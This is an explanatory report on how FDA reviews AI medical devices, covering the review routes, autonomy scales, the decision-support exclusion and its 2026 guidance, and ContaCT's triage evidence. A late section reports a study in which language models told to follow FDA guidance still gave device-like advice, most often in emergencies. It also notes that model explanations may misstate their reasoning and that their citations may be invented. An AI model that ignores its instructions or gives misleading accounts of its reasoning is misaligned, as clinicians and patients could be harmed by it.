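# How FDA review of AI medical devices varies with the device's clinical autonomy

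## What FDA reviews and how clinical autonomy is described

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States. Since 1995 it has authorized more than 1,600 devices that use artificial intelligence (AI), most of them for radiology. Some sharpen a scan or outline an organ. Others mark a suspicious spot for a radiologist to examine, and a few return a diagnosis that no clinician has checked. Clinical autonomy is the extent to which software reaches a medical conclusion, or takes a medical action, without a clinician's judgment.

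FDA reviews AI software under the same law that covers syringes and pacemakers, and has no separate license for AI. That law sorts products by purpose and risk, so any effect of autonomy on a product's review comes through those general categories.

### When software is a medical device

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device largely by its purpose, so software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease. The same program for measuring shadows on X-rays is a device if the maker sells it to hospitals for finding lung disease, but probably not if the maker sells it for teaching anatomy.

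A product's intended use is what its maker says it is for, including who uses it and how they use its output. FDA infers this from labels, advertising and other claims. For example, according to *"Deregulation" on the Menu* by the law firm Sheppard Mullin (2026), a consumer wearable that estimates blood glucose can count as a wellness aid under FDA's current policy if the maker offers it for understanding food choices, but not if the maker offers it to people with diabetes for managing their disease.

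Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The act excluded software for hospital administration, for healthy living unrelated to disease, for keeping patient records, and for storing or displaying certain data, along with some decision support for clinicians (Congressional Research Service, 2026, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*). The decision-support exclusion does not cover software that analyzes medical images, so a program that interprets chest X-rays for patient care is a device even if a radiologist checks its work.

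### The three risk classes

Every device belongs to one of three classes. FDA (2021), in its final rule on new device types, restated the legal criteria:

- **Class I:** General controls are enough to give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. These are duties that fall on all device makers, such as registering with FDA and reporting injuries.
- **Class II:** General controls are not enough, but FDA knows enough about the device to write special controls, such as particular tests or labels, that close the gap.
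- **Class III:** FDA lacks the information to rely on either kind of control, and the device supports life, is substantially important in preventing harm to health, or may pose an unreasonable risk of illness or injury.

These criteria are based partly on how much harm a device could do and partly on whether anyone knows how to control that harm. They do not mention autonomy. A device can move to a lower class as people gain experience with it. Most AI devices so far have been Class II, according to the Congressional Research Service.

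### 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval

Most Class II devices reach the market through a 510(k), which takes its name from a section of the act. The maker has to show "substantial equivalence" to a device already legally on sale, the predicate. The review runs roughly as follows:

1. The maker names a predicate.
2. FDA checks that the new device has the same intended use as the predicate.
3. FDA compares the technology. If it differs, FDA considers whether the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.
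4. If they do not, FDA examines the test data to see whether the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

A successful 510(k) shows that a product is about as good as one hospitals can already buy, but does not show that patients do better with the product.

FDA can exempt a Class II device type from 510(k) review. In October 2025 a petition requested a partial exemption for four types of radiology software that detect, diagnose or triage. FDA refused in a letter of April 1, 2026 to the consultancy Rubrum Advising, as AuntMinnie reported in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. FDA's reasons included variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review in *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. FDA's news log, *CDRH New* (2026), has a September 16 entry for another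 Federal Register notice on exempting these kinds of software.

A product with no predicate cannot pass the first step of a 510(k), and by law it starts in Class III, however small its risk. Congress created the De Novo route in 1997 to deal with this. FDA's page *De Novo Classification Request* describes two ways to enter. A maker can file a 510(k) first and wait for FDA to find that the device has no predicate, has a new intended use, or differs in ways that raise different safety questions. It can also file a De Novo request directly if it concludes that no predicate exists.

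FDA then confirms that no existing device type fits. It judges whether general and special controls would give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and whether the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks. The agency aims to decide within 150 review days, not counting the time it spends waiting for the maker's answers, which can take up to 180 days. If FDA declines the request, the device stays in Class III, and the maker must come back with more data or apply for premarket approval.

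A De Novo grant lets the maker sell its product and creates a regulation, including special controls, for that type of device. Competitors can then file a 510(k) using the first product as their predicate.

IDx-DR, the best-known case in AI, examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a physician reading the image. *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (IntuitionLabs, 2026) dates its De Novo authorization, in Class II, to April 11, 2018. A rival program, Eyenuk's EyeArt, also works without a physician's reading. It did not need its own De Novo request because FDA cleared it in 2020 through a 510(k) with IDx-DR as the predicate.

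A device classification can take effect years before the FDA writes it into regulation. PolicyRisk's *FDA Eases Path for AI Radiology Tools* describes a June 2026 order that put into regulation a type of radiology software whose classification had applied since February 2023.

Premarket approval (PMA) is for devices that remain in Class III. The maker cannot rely on a predicate and must prove safety and effectiveness with evidence from the device itself. The application includes study protocols, results, adverse reactions and complications, according to IntuitionLabs. FDA may send a first-of-a-kind device to an outside panel that meets in public. Later changes to the device generally need a supplement to the approval.

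News about AI devices often mentions Breakthrough designation, which gives a device's maker earlier and more frequent contact with FDA reviewers and priority in the review queue. FDA grants it to devices that may treat or diagnose life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions more effectively, and that also meet another criterion, such as having no approved alternative. The maker still needs a 510(k) clearance, a De Novo grant or a premarket approval before it can sell the device. *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (IntuitionLabs, 2026) cites a STAT News count of more than 1,200 designations.

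FDA has recently granted Breakthrough Device designations to several generative AI products, which write text instead of marking images. Aidoc received one for software that drafts chest X-ray reports (*FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, Imaging Technology News, 2026), and Harrison.ai announced one for its own report-drafting software (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). As of June 2026, FDA did not appear to have authorized any generative AI device for sale, according to the Congressional Research Service.

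### How many devices took each route

FDA keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices. The version updated on September 4, 2026 has 1,614 entries, with decisions up to June 29. FDA does not publish a breakdown by review route, but the first letters of each entry's submission number show its route, and IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, used them to tally the entries. In *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, Innolitics (2026) counted the authorizations from April to June 2026.

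| Route | FDA's list, September 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 1,553 (96.2%) | 84 |
| De Novo | 40 (2.5%) | 2 |
| Premarket approval | 21 (1.3%) | 0 |
| Total | 1,614 | 86 |

These totals are approximate. FDA finds devices mainly by searching public summaries and classifications for AI-related terms, and its page *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* warns that the list is not comprehensive. FDA also adds older devices to the list late, which helps explain why counts for the same year differ slightly. MedTech Dive counted 331 authorizations for 2025 from the March version of the list, while IntuitionLabs counted 335 from the September version. Authorizations have still clearly grown, since the same tally shows only 42 in the two decades to 2015.

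The list has no column for autonomy, so the dominance of the 510(k) pathway is not evidence that nearly all AI devices are assistive. For example, the 84 clearances in the second-quarter sample include software that removes noise from X-ray video, software that moves suspicious mammograms up a radiologist's queue, and a flu and COVID-19 test for lay users.

Both De Novo grants went to products that support a clinician. These products needed De Novo review because they were new types of device. One, neuropacs, classifies patterns on brain scans to help neurologists tell Parkinson's disease from two similar disorders. FDA limited it to supplementing other tests. The other, DeepView, identifies burned skin that is unlikely to heal within 21 days.

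FDA takes longer to review new types of device, which go through De Novo requests. Innolitics found a median of 170.5 days from receipt to decision for ordinary 510(k)s and 29 days for "special" 510(k)s, a shorter form for certain changes to a maker's own product. The two De Novo requests took 328 and 485 days.

### Two scales of autonomy

The American Medical Association (AMA), which maintains the billing codes US physicians use, sorts AI services into three levels. Assistive software detects clinically relevant data, and augmentative software analyzes or quantifies data. In both cases, a physician interprets the result. Autonomous software interprets the data and draws conclusions itself.

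The AMA also divides autonomous software by what it leaves to the physician. At the least autonomous level, the software offers a diagnosis or a plan, and a physician must act to carry it out. At the next level, the software starts the process but alerts a physician, who can override it. At the most autonomous level, the software starts managing the patient's care, and a physician who objects must step in.

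Device regulators have a scale of their own. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national agencies that includes FDA, separates software by how much weight its output carries in care:

- Software **informs** care when it adds background that triggers no immediate or near-term action.
- It **drives** care when it helps with a diagnosis or treatment, or guides what happens next. Triage falls here.
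- It **diagnoses or treats** when people act on its output immediately or in the near term.

The forum then combines this with how serious the patient's situation is to define four risk categories. The highest is for software that diagnoses or treats in a critical situation.

The two scales overlap, but the AMA's levels are based on what the physician still has to do, while the forum's are based on what depends on the output. A hypothetical chest X-ray program that looks for collapsed lungs could be classified differently if its intended-use sentence changed.

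| Version | Intended-use sentence | AMA level | Forum's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | "Measures a collapsed lung that a radiologist has already diagnosed, for the patient's record." | Augmentative | Informs |
| Mark | "Marks areas that may show a collapsed lung, for a radiologist who reads the whole image." | Assistive | Drives |
| Score | "Estimates how likely a marked area is to be a collapsed lung, to aid the radiologist's diagnosis." | Augmentative | Drives |
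| Diagnose | "Reports whether an adult has a collapsed lung, for emergency staff to act on without a radiologist's reading." | Autonomous | Diagnoses or treats |

A real example of the Mark version is DeepHealth's software, which detects and locates suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. It received 510(k) clearance in September 2026, according to *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026). The same neural network could be used in the Mark, Score and Diagnose versions. The maker would change what the screen displays and the claims on the label, and would then need to give FDA different evidence.

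FDA now uses the forum's work less formally. On January 7, 2026, it withdrew a 2017 guidance document on the clinical evaluation of software, according to Sheppard Mullin. FDA had used that document to adopt a text from the forum, which calls for makers to show that the software's output has a sound scientific link to the medical condition, that the software computes the output correctly, and that the output is clinically meaningful in the intended patients.

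Makers can no longer cite the document as FDA's current recommendation. But the guidance never bound them or the agency, and its withdrawal did not change the device definition, the three classes, the routes or any existing special control. The forum's own text also remains in place. Eight months after the withdrawal, IntuitionLabs still described the forum's three-part scheme as used throughout FDA's guidance on AI.

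### How autonomy affects the route

Autonomy alone does not determine whether a device goes through 510(k), De Novo or premarket approval, and it is not one of the legal criteria. IDx-DR and EyeArt both diagnose without a physician, but IDx-DR went through De Novo and EyeArt went through 510(k).

FDA's requirements for mammography software changed even though the radiologist's role stayed the same. ImageChecker, which marks suspicious areas on mammograms for a radiologist, needed premarket approval in 1998. In January 2020, FDA moved software of this kind from Class III to Class II in an order published in the Federal Register as *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020). Manufacturers could then file a 510(k) for new products. FDA made the change because it had become confident that special controls could manage the risk.

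Autonomy still matters because it changes what the criteria do mention. If a company already sells the Mark version and wants to sell the Diagnose version, the obvious predicate is the Mark version. But the Mark version's intended use includes a radiologist who reads every image, and the Diagnose label removes the radiologist. FDA would very likely find that this is a new intended use or that it raises different questions of safety, and either finding blocks the 510(k).

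Some regulations include the clinician's role in the definition of the device type. Triage software, for example, reorders the queue of images awaiting a radiologist. FDA's regulation describes it as running in parallel with the standard of care, which "remains the default option for all ..." A program that replaced the radiologist's reading would fall outside that type, regardless of its accuracy.

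The Diagnose version carries more risk because a patient may go home if it overlooks a collapsed lung, whereas a radiologist may still see one that the Mark version overlooks. For the first product like the Diagnose version, FDA would have to decide whether special controls, such as a minimum accuracy in a clinical trial or limits on which patients it may be used for, could reduce that risk enough. If so, the product could enter Class II through De Novo; otherwise, it would need premarket approval.

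Once FDA has granted one such request, another maker whose device has the same intended use can file a 510(k). Autonomy therefore affects the first maker's review route much more than that of later makers, although later makers must still do the testing that the special controls require. FDA may eventually consider autonomy more explicitly. A discussion paper on generative AI, which FDA (2026) announced in August, includes a two-axis grid for rating risk, but it does not change policy.

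### Sensitivity, specificity and the reference standard

Whatever the route, a diagnostic device needs evidence of its accuracy. Accuracy is measured against a reference standard, which is the best available answer to whether each patient has the condition. For the imagined program, the standard might be a CT scan or the majority view of three experienced radiologists. The choice matters because a program that repeats the mistakes of its reference panel will score well on the cases the panel got wrong.

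Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Suppose the program analyzes 1,000 chest X-rays, and the reference standard shows a collapsed lung in 50 of them. It flags 45 of the 50, so its sensitivity is 45/50, or 90%. It clears 855 of the other 950, so its specificity is 855/950, also 90%.

Even with those figures, the program raises 45 correct flags and 95 false ones, so only 32% of its 140 flags are correct. This share, the positive predictive value, depends on how common the condition is. In a ward where half of 1,000 patients had a collapsed lung, the same program would raise 450 correct flags and 50 false ones, and 90% would be correct. A test result from one hospital may therefore not apply at another whose patients differ.

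The maker can also set the program to flag fainter signs, which raises sensitivity but usually lowers specificity. The best balance between the two depends on who sees the output. A radiologist who reads every image can dismiss the 95 false flags, though this takes time, and has a chance of catching the five collapsed lungs that the program missed. Emergency staff who rely on the Diagnose version would treat or recall 95 healthy people, and nobody would recheck the X-rays of the five missed patients.

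## Decision support that falls outside FDA review

Some clinical software reaches hospitals without FDA reviewing any evidence of its accuracy, because Congress removed it from the definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Typical examples are drug-interaction warnings, reminders about overdue screening and lists of treatments that match a guideline. The exclusion is the closest thing in device law to a test of clinical autonomy, since it depends partly on whether a clinician can check a recommendation and decide independently.

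### The four criteria

The exclusion applies to a software function, meaning one of the things a product does, so the same product can contain excluded functions and device functions. The statute is on govinfo, the federal government's document service. Under it, a function falls outside the device definition if its maker intends it to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
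2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as studies and guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives one recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

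The first two criteria sort software by its inputs. FDA explains how it currently interprets them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that does not bind manufacturers. A CT scan is an image, but the radiologist's written report on it is medical information. A single laboratory glucose result is also medical information, while the steady readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern. FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two, and its examples can be hard to predict. Software that tracks a lung patient's average daily steps can fall outside the device definition, but according to the examples in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the same document, software that analyzes five successive intervals between heartbeats cannot.

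Under the third criterion, the user must be a licensed, registered or certified professional, which includes nurses and pharmacists as well as physicians. FDA accepts a ranked or unranked list of options as output, but not a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive," which in FDA's view goes beyond supporting a professional.

### What a clinician must be able to review

The fourth criterion separates software that a clinician can check from software that a clinician has to trust. FDA recommends that the maker tell the clinician:

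- who should use the software, and for which patients
- which inputs it needs and how to obtain them
- how the maker developed and tested the algorithm, on what data and with what results
- what is known and unknown about the patient at hand, including missing or unexpected data

A maker may use another method if the clinician can still review the basis of the recommendation.

FDA describes two example tools that work in nearly the same way, but it considers only one of them a device. One ranks chemotherapy drugs and the other ranks depression treatments. Each takes the patient's diagnosis and demographics from the medical record and searches a database of clinical studies for reported outcomes. The chemotherapy tool is not a device because its maker supplies the full study reports with a summary of each study's strength, points out the studies that best match the patient and adds warnings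 from the drugs' labels. The depression tool is a device because its maker leaves out the full reports and does not identify the best-matching studies.

The two tools could use the same algorithm and be equally accurate, and accuracy is not one of the four criteria. A maker may therefore be able to take a product out of FDA review by showing the clinician more information.

The disclosure has to be specific, though. In another example that Innolitics transcribed, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, and its maker tells clinicians that the algorithm was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. FDA still counts the software as a device because the clinician cannot see which parts of the patient's record it used, whether the test data were independent of the development data, or which variables influenced the recommendation.

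FDA treats software that supports urgent decisions as a device no matter how much the software discloses, reasoning that a clinician who must act at once is unlikely to have time to review the information. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, is therefore a device even if it uses only ordinary entries in the patient's record.

### What changed in January 2026

FDA issued final guidance on the exclusion in September 2022 and replaced it on January 6, 2026. It did not seek public comment on the replacement, which the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, called unusual for changes of this size. FDA issued a corrected version on January 29. Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), despite its title, is a transcript of the 2022 guidance and remains available.

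| Issue | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | Fails the third criterion | Still fails, but FDA does not enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Risk score | Counts as a specific output, so it fails the third criterion | FDA deleted that statement and declines to enforce the rules for some scores |
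| Time-critical decision | Fails the third and fourth criteria | Fails the fourth criterion, though FDA's examples often cite both |
| Transparency | Describe the logic or methods, the data and the validation | Summarize the general approach, at a level that suits the user, and describe the data and validation |
| Automation bias | A reason to distrust single outputs and urgent uses | A reason to distrust urgent uses and high levels of automation |

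The law firm Covington pointed out that the 2022 guidance seemed to require software to list several options even when only one was medically sensible. FDA now says it will not act against software that makes a single recommendation when only one option is "clinically appropriate," such as a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics. But it has not explained how a maker should establish that only one option is appropriate.

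Whether FDA regulates a risk score depends on the score's time horizon and inputs. FDA will not regulate a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. It will regulate that program if the prediction covers the next 24 hours, or if the inputs also include genetic variants with no established relevance. The agency gives no cutoff between 24 hours and the long term. In one of its examples, it will not regulate a score that predicts complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. A program that uses daily readings to predict hospitalization for heart failure remains a device.

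Moving time-critical decisions from the third criterion to the fourth changed almost nothing in practice, because software has to meet all four. But it put FDA's position on firmer legal ground. The third criterion doesn't mention urgency, while the fourth requires that clinicians be able to "independently review" the basis for a recommendation, which takes time.

Gonzalez and Newberger considered the 2022 transparency requirements "virtually impossible to meet" and expect FDA to accept less detail now. FDA also warns makers against information overload. This warning is sensible, since a clinician may miss the important sentence in forty pages of validation data, but it also gives makers with proprietary algorithms a reason to disclose less.

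### What the law excludes and what FDA declines to enforce

The drug list and the single antibiotic suggestion can both be sold without FDA review, but for different reasons. The drug list meets all four criteria, so it is not a device. The antibiotic program does not meet the third criterion, so it is a device, but FDA has chosen not to enforce the requirements that apply to it, which is called enforcement discretion.

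FDA can end its discretion by revising the guidance, and it can revise the guidance without a comment period, as it did in January. Recovering authority over excluded software is harder. The Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose department includes FDA, must find that using the software is reasonably likely to cause serious harm to health. The secretary must then publish the evidence in a proposed order, allow at least 30 days for comment and issue a final order. The statute also preserves FDA's authority over software that meets the criteria for Class III.

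FDA gives hospitals no assurance that either product works. It recommends that makers describe their validation results to clinicians, but it does not review those results before the sale. Gonzalez and Newberger think FDA has at times been too cautious about low-risk software, but they worry that risk scores and likely diagnoses could harm patients if makers have not validated them properly.

### Three products against the four criteria

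The table applies the criteria to FDA's chemotherapy example and to two hypothetical products. One is the least autonomous version of the collapsed-lung program, which measures a collapse that a radiologist has already diagnosed. The other is a chatbot whose maker offers it to patients for advice about their symptoms.

| Criterion | Chemotherapy list | Lung measurement | Patient chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
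| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Meets | Fails | Meets, if patients only type text |
| 2. Uses medical information | Meets | Fails | Meets, if it draws on accepted sources |
| 3. Supports a professional | Meets | Arguably meets | Fails |
| 4. Professional can review the basis | Meets | Could meet | Fails |
| Result | Not a device | Device | Device |

Small changes could make the software that lists chemotherapy options a medical device. If it also analyzed a file of the patient's genetic variants to choose the drugs, it would fail the first criterion, because FDA treats genetic sequences as patterns. If it named only one drug when several were reasonable, it would fail the third criterion, and the new enforcement discretion would not cover it.

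The lung program has hardly any autonomy, since a radiologist has made the diagnosis, can see the X-ray and could repeat the measurement by hand. It is still a device, because FDA includes "making measurements" among the kinds of image analysis that fail the first criterion. Offering several possibilities does not exempt image-analysis software either. FDA gives the example of a program that returns a ranked list of possible diagnoses from an image, which it counts as a device based on the first two criteria alone.

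FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that drafts a summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation from a radiologist's written findings rather than from the image, provided a professional reviews and finalizes the summary. Such software arguably influences the diagnosis more than a program that measures a known collapse. The first criterion concerns the data the software uses, so a maker of image software cannot leave FDA's jurisdiction by giving the clinician more control. Doing so can only affect what evidence FDA expects, such as algorithm tests and reader studies.

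### Advice to patients

The chatbot does not qualify for the exclusion because its user is a patient. Congress wrote the third and fourth criteria for software used by health care professionals, and FDA takes the position that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. One of FDA's examples is software that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes. FDA's position applies however well the software explains its recommendations, so a chatbot for patients could cite a guideline for every sentence and still not qualify.

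Some patient software still avoids review because older FDA policies extend enforcement discretion to it. Drafts of the decision-support guidance proposed such discretion for certain consumer tools, according to Covington, but the 2022 version omitted it and the 2026 version did not restore it. FDA also did not address symptom checkers or health chatbots in the 2026 guidance. It planned to revise a separate policy on mobile medical apps during fiscal year 2026, which might clarify which patient software is subject to review.

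The status of a general-purpose chatbot is harder to determine, because a product is a device only if its maker intends a medical use. An article in the National Law Review concludes that FDA could not regulate a chatbot merely because the company knows people use it for medical advice. The company would have to promote or encourage that use. Some health applications built on language models guide professionals and others guide laypeople. *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025) argues that developers and regulators need to address how to treat these applications as a group.

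ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for health questions, has made the issue pressing. Martin and Peile, in *AI in Medicine*, argue that its intended use already includes diagnosis from symptoms and referral, which would make it an unregulated medical device. Their argument depends on treating what the product does as evidence of what its maker intends. FDA does look beyond the label when it infers intended use, but OpenAI could point to a disclaimer that the service is not for diagnosis.

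A randomized trial in *Nature Medicine*, summarized in the urgent-care journal JUCM, gives some reason to treat software for patients differently from software for professionals. Researchers asked 1,298 people to choose the right action in 10 medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache after a night out. One group used a language model and the control group used ordinary online search. The models assessed the scenarios accurately when tested alone, but people who used them made no better decisions than the control group. Testing a patient chatbot by itself could therefore badly overstate its value.

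### Whether the 2022 guidance went beyond the statute

Many lawyers and software companies thought FDA's 2022 interpretation of the statute covered products that Congress had exempted from regulation. The law firm King & Spalding made this argument in detail in *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance*. Under the statute, software meets the third criterion if it supports a professional or provides recommendations. FDA had added that the software must not give a specific output, serve time-critical decisions or replace the professional's judgment. The firm found no basis for these conditions in the statute and suggested that companies sue.

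The firm also found the FDA's treatment of risk scores inconsistent. A program that stated a patient's risk of a disease counted as a device, but one that used family history and a gene test to suggest more frequent mammograms did not. Both programs identify patients at high risk, though only the first states the risk, either as a number or in words.

A 2019 FDA draft used the international forum's distinction between software that informs care and software that drives it. FDA dropped that framework in 2022, according to Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022). King & Spalding thought the distinction had survived in different words, since FDA now contrasted informing a clinician with directing one.

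In February 2023 the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, petitioned FDA to withdraw the guidance. *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2023) reported the group's argument that transparency should determine whether FDA reviews the software. The coalition reasoned that if clinicians can see how the software reached its recommendation and draw their own conclusions, any mistake is a matter of medical practice, which state boards oversee. According to MedTech Dive, the group also wanted FDA to allow single recommendations and stop treating urgency as automatically decisive. Barbara Evans, a law professor, filed a second petition that July on First Amendment grounds (McCarty, 2023, *FDA's guidance for clinical decision support draws second request for withdrawal*).

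The statute's text gave FDA some support. Congress wrote "recommendations" in the plural, and it excluded software only where the maker does not intend clinicians to rely primarily on the output. In 2022 the agency argued that a clinician who sees one answer is more likely to accept it without looking further. Some developers, including Bayesian Health, which makes sepsis-detection software, also welcomed the clearer rules.

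The critics still seem to have the stronger argument on single recommendations. The plural "recommendations" is weak evidence that Congress wanted a list every time, and the statute already contains a procedure for regaining authority over dangerous software. That procedure requires the secretary to consider how far the software supports clinical judgment and whether a professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis for its recommendations. FDA had built much the same concerns into the third criterion through guidance. The 2026 revision did not settle the dispute, because FDA kept its interpretation and only stopped enforcing part of it.

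### Whether clinicians will check

The fourth criterion depends on whether the maker intends and enables clinicians to review the basis of a recommendation. It does not require evidence that they do. A doctor may accept the top drug on a list without opening any of the studies, and the software would still be outside the device definition.

FDA calls this problem automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. A clinician may follow wrong advice, or may fail to act because the software gave no prompt. FDA says makers may "in some cases" need usability testing to check whether their design meets the fourth criterion. It does not ask every maker to measure how often clinicians catch a wrong recommendation, as experiments on automation bias try to do.

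The 2026 guidance makes the gap somewhat wider. In it, FDA stopped enforcing the rules for some single outputs and removed its 2022 warning that single outputs may encourage automation bias. FDA did not cite new evidence that clinicians had become better at questioning these outputs.

Generative AI is even harder to check. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (2026) argues that language models fail the fourth criterion because a clinician cannot inspect the computation behind an answer. The model's explanation is also generated output and may not describe how it reached the answer. Its citations may be invented or may not support the claim.

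FDA probably does not require that clinicians be able to follow a model's hidden computation. A clinician can check a suggested drug against a linked guideline without knowing how the model chose the drug. Unreliable citations are a more serious problem, because the clinician would have to open and read every source to detect them. FDA has not said how it would apply the criterion here. Covington notes that the 2026 guidance does not discuss AI directly, even though FDA presented it as an AI policy.

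### Device-like advice from general-purpose language models

A maker of conventional software can decide in advance to show only lists, and only for non-urgent questions. A language model writes free text, so its maker has less control over the form of its advice. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) tested whether instructions could keep two popular models within FDA's 2022 guidance, which still applied at the time. They told the models to comply with the guidance and presented them with a range of simulated clinical scenarios, but the models readily gave device-like decision support. This happened most often in simulated emergencies, according to Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety, Ethics*.

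The preprint described such output as a violation of FDA's requirements. The journal version, *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), dropped that wording from its abstract and called for regulation if hospitals formally deploy these models for clinical use. The later wording fits the law better because a model's answer does not by itself establish what its maker intends. The study tested only two models, both now at least two years old, so it cannot show how often current models would ignore the same instruction.

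The emergency results matter most under today's guidance because advice for an emergency would still fail the fourth criterion, while some single recommendations that counted as device-like in 2024 might now qualify for enforcement discretion. A company that wants to sell a language model to clinicians as non-device decision support would need a way to stop it from giving emergency advice, and an instruction was not enough to stop the models in this study.

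## Algorithm tests and reader studies for software that assists a clinician

Software that analyzes a medical image does not qualify for the decision-support exclusion, even if a clinician can easily check its work, so its maker has to submit evidence to FDA. The radiology regulations include four device types for software that looks for disease in an image and leaves the decision to a clinician. The types differ in how much information the software gives the clinician.

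| Device type | Regulation | What the software adds | What the clinician still does | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage (CADt) | 21 CFR 892.2080 | Flags an exam for earlier review | Reads every exam as usual | Accuracy of the algorithm alone, and time saved |
| Detection (CADe) | 21 CFR 892.2070 | Marks places that may be abnormal | Reads the whole image and judges each mark | Clinicians' accuracy with and without the software |
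| Diagnosis (CADx) | 21 CFR 892.2060 | Characterizes a lesion as more or less suspicious for cancer | Makes the diagnosis and decides on care | Clinicians' accuracy with and without the software |
| Combined detection and diagnosis | 21 CFR 892.2090 | Marks findings and characterizes them | Accepts or rejects both | Clinicians' accuracy with and without the software |

For triage software, FDA has accepted tests of the algorithm with no clinician involved. For the other three types, the maker generally has to show that clinicians do better with the software than without it. The exemption petition that FDA refused in April 2026 also separated triage software from the other three types. According to FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025), a maker's earlier clearance for any of those three would have counted for all three, but triage software would have needed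 an earlier triage clearance.

### Triage software

Triage software analyzes images and notifies chosen clinicians when a time-sensitive image is waiting. FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) defines it as software that does not point to a location in the image or remove any exam from the reading queue. A radiologist therefore still reads every exam, including those the software did not flag.

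The type began with ContaCT, a program from the company Viz.ai that looks for a blocked major artery in the brain, the cause of some of the most severe strokes. Viz.ai filed a De Novo request on September 29, 2017, and FDA granted it on February 13, 2018. The special controls that came with the grant require:

- a standalone test, which measures the algorithm's output against a reference standard
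- results showing "effective triage," for example that clinicians review urgent images sooner
- enough test cases from important groups, such as patients with related diseases or scans from different equipment, to estimate accuracy in each
- labeling that describes the tests, the results and the situations in which the software may fail

FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *ContaCT*, explains how Viz.ai met FDA's requirements for its ContaCT software. The hospital's system sends ContaCT a copy of each CT angiogram, a scan in which injected dye makes the arteries visible. The software traces the large vessels and measures how far the dye extends along them. If that length falls below a fixed threshold, the software alerts a neurovascular specialist by phone. The specialist can preview compressed images on the phone but must open the full images on a diagnostic screen before making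 decisions about care.

Viz.ai tested ContaCT's algorithm on 300 past scans from two US sites, about half of them with a blockage. Neuroradiologists reviewed every scan to set the reference standard, and another settled disagreements. Sensitivity was 87.8%, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 81.2% to 92.5%. Specificity was 89.6%, with an interval of 83.7% to 93.9%. The software exceeded the targets Viz.ai had set in advance, but FDA blacked out those targets, so the public can't tell how high they were.

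Viz.ai could also exclude scans with metal artifacts, missing slices, slices thicker than 0.625 mm or badly timed contrast dye. These exclusions are partly realistic, because ContaCT also rejects unsuitable scans in clinical use. But a patient whose scan it rejects gets no alert, and the reported sensitivity does not count such patients.

To compare times, Viz.ai needed to know when radiologists had told a specialist about each blockage. Only 85 of the 300 radiology reports recorded that time. Of those 85 patients, 44 had a blockage that ContaCT also found.

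| Time from scan to notification, 44 patients | Usual care | ContaCT |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 58.7 minutes | 7.3 minutes |
| Median | 51.5 minutes | 5.6 minutes |

ContaCT was faster in 42 of the 44 cases, by as much as 206 minutes. In the worst case it was about 13 minutes slower.

The mean saving of 51 minutes applies only to blockages that the software found. If it saved no time on the blockages it missed, and the others it found resembled these 44, the average saving across all patients with a blockage would be about 45 minutes. FDA acknowledged that the small subset might bias the result but judged the difference too large for bias alone to explain. That seems right about the direction of the effect, but its size is less certain because radiologists may have recorded times more often for some kinds of patient than for others. Viz.ai also measured when the software sent its alert, which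 a specialist who is operating or asleep may not see for some time.

ContaCT's developer did not run a reader study, in which clinicians interpret cases with and without the software. FDA accepted this because ContaCT gives no diagnostic output apart from the notification. The agency also saw no major risks, since usual care continues in parallel. If the software misses a blockage, the case stays in the normal workflow, and a false alert takes a little of a specialist's time.

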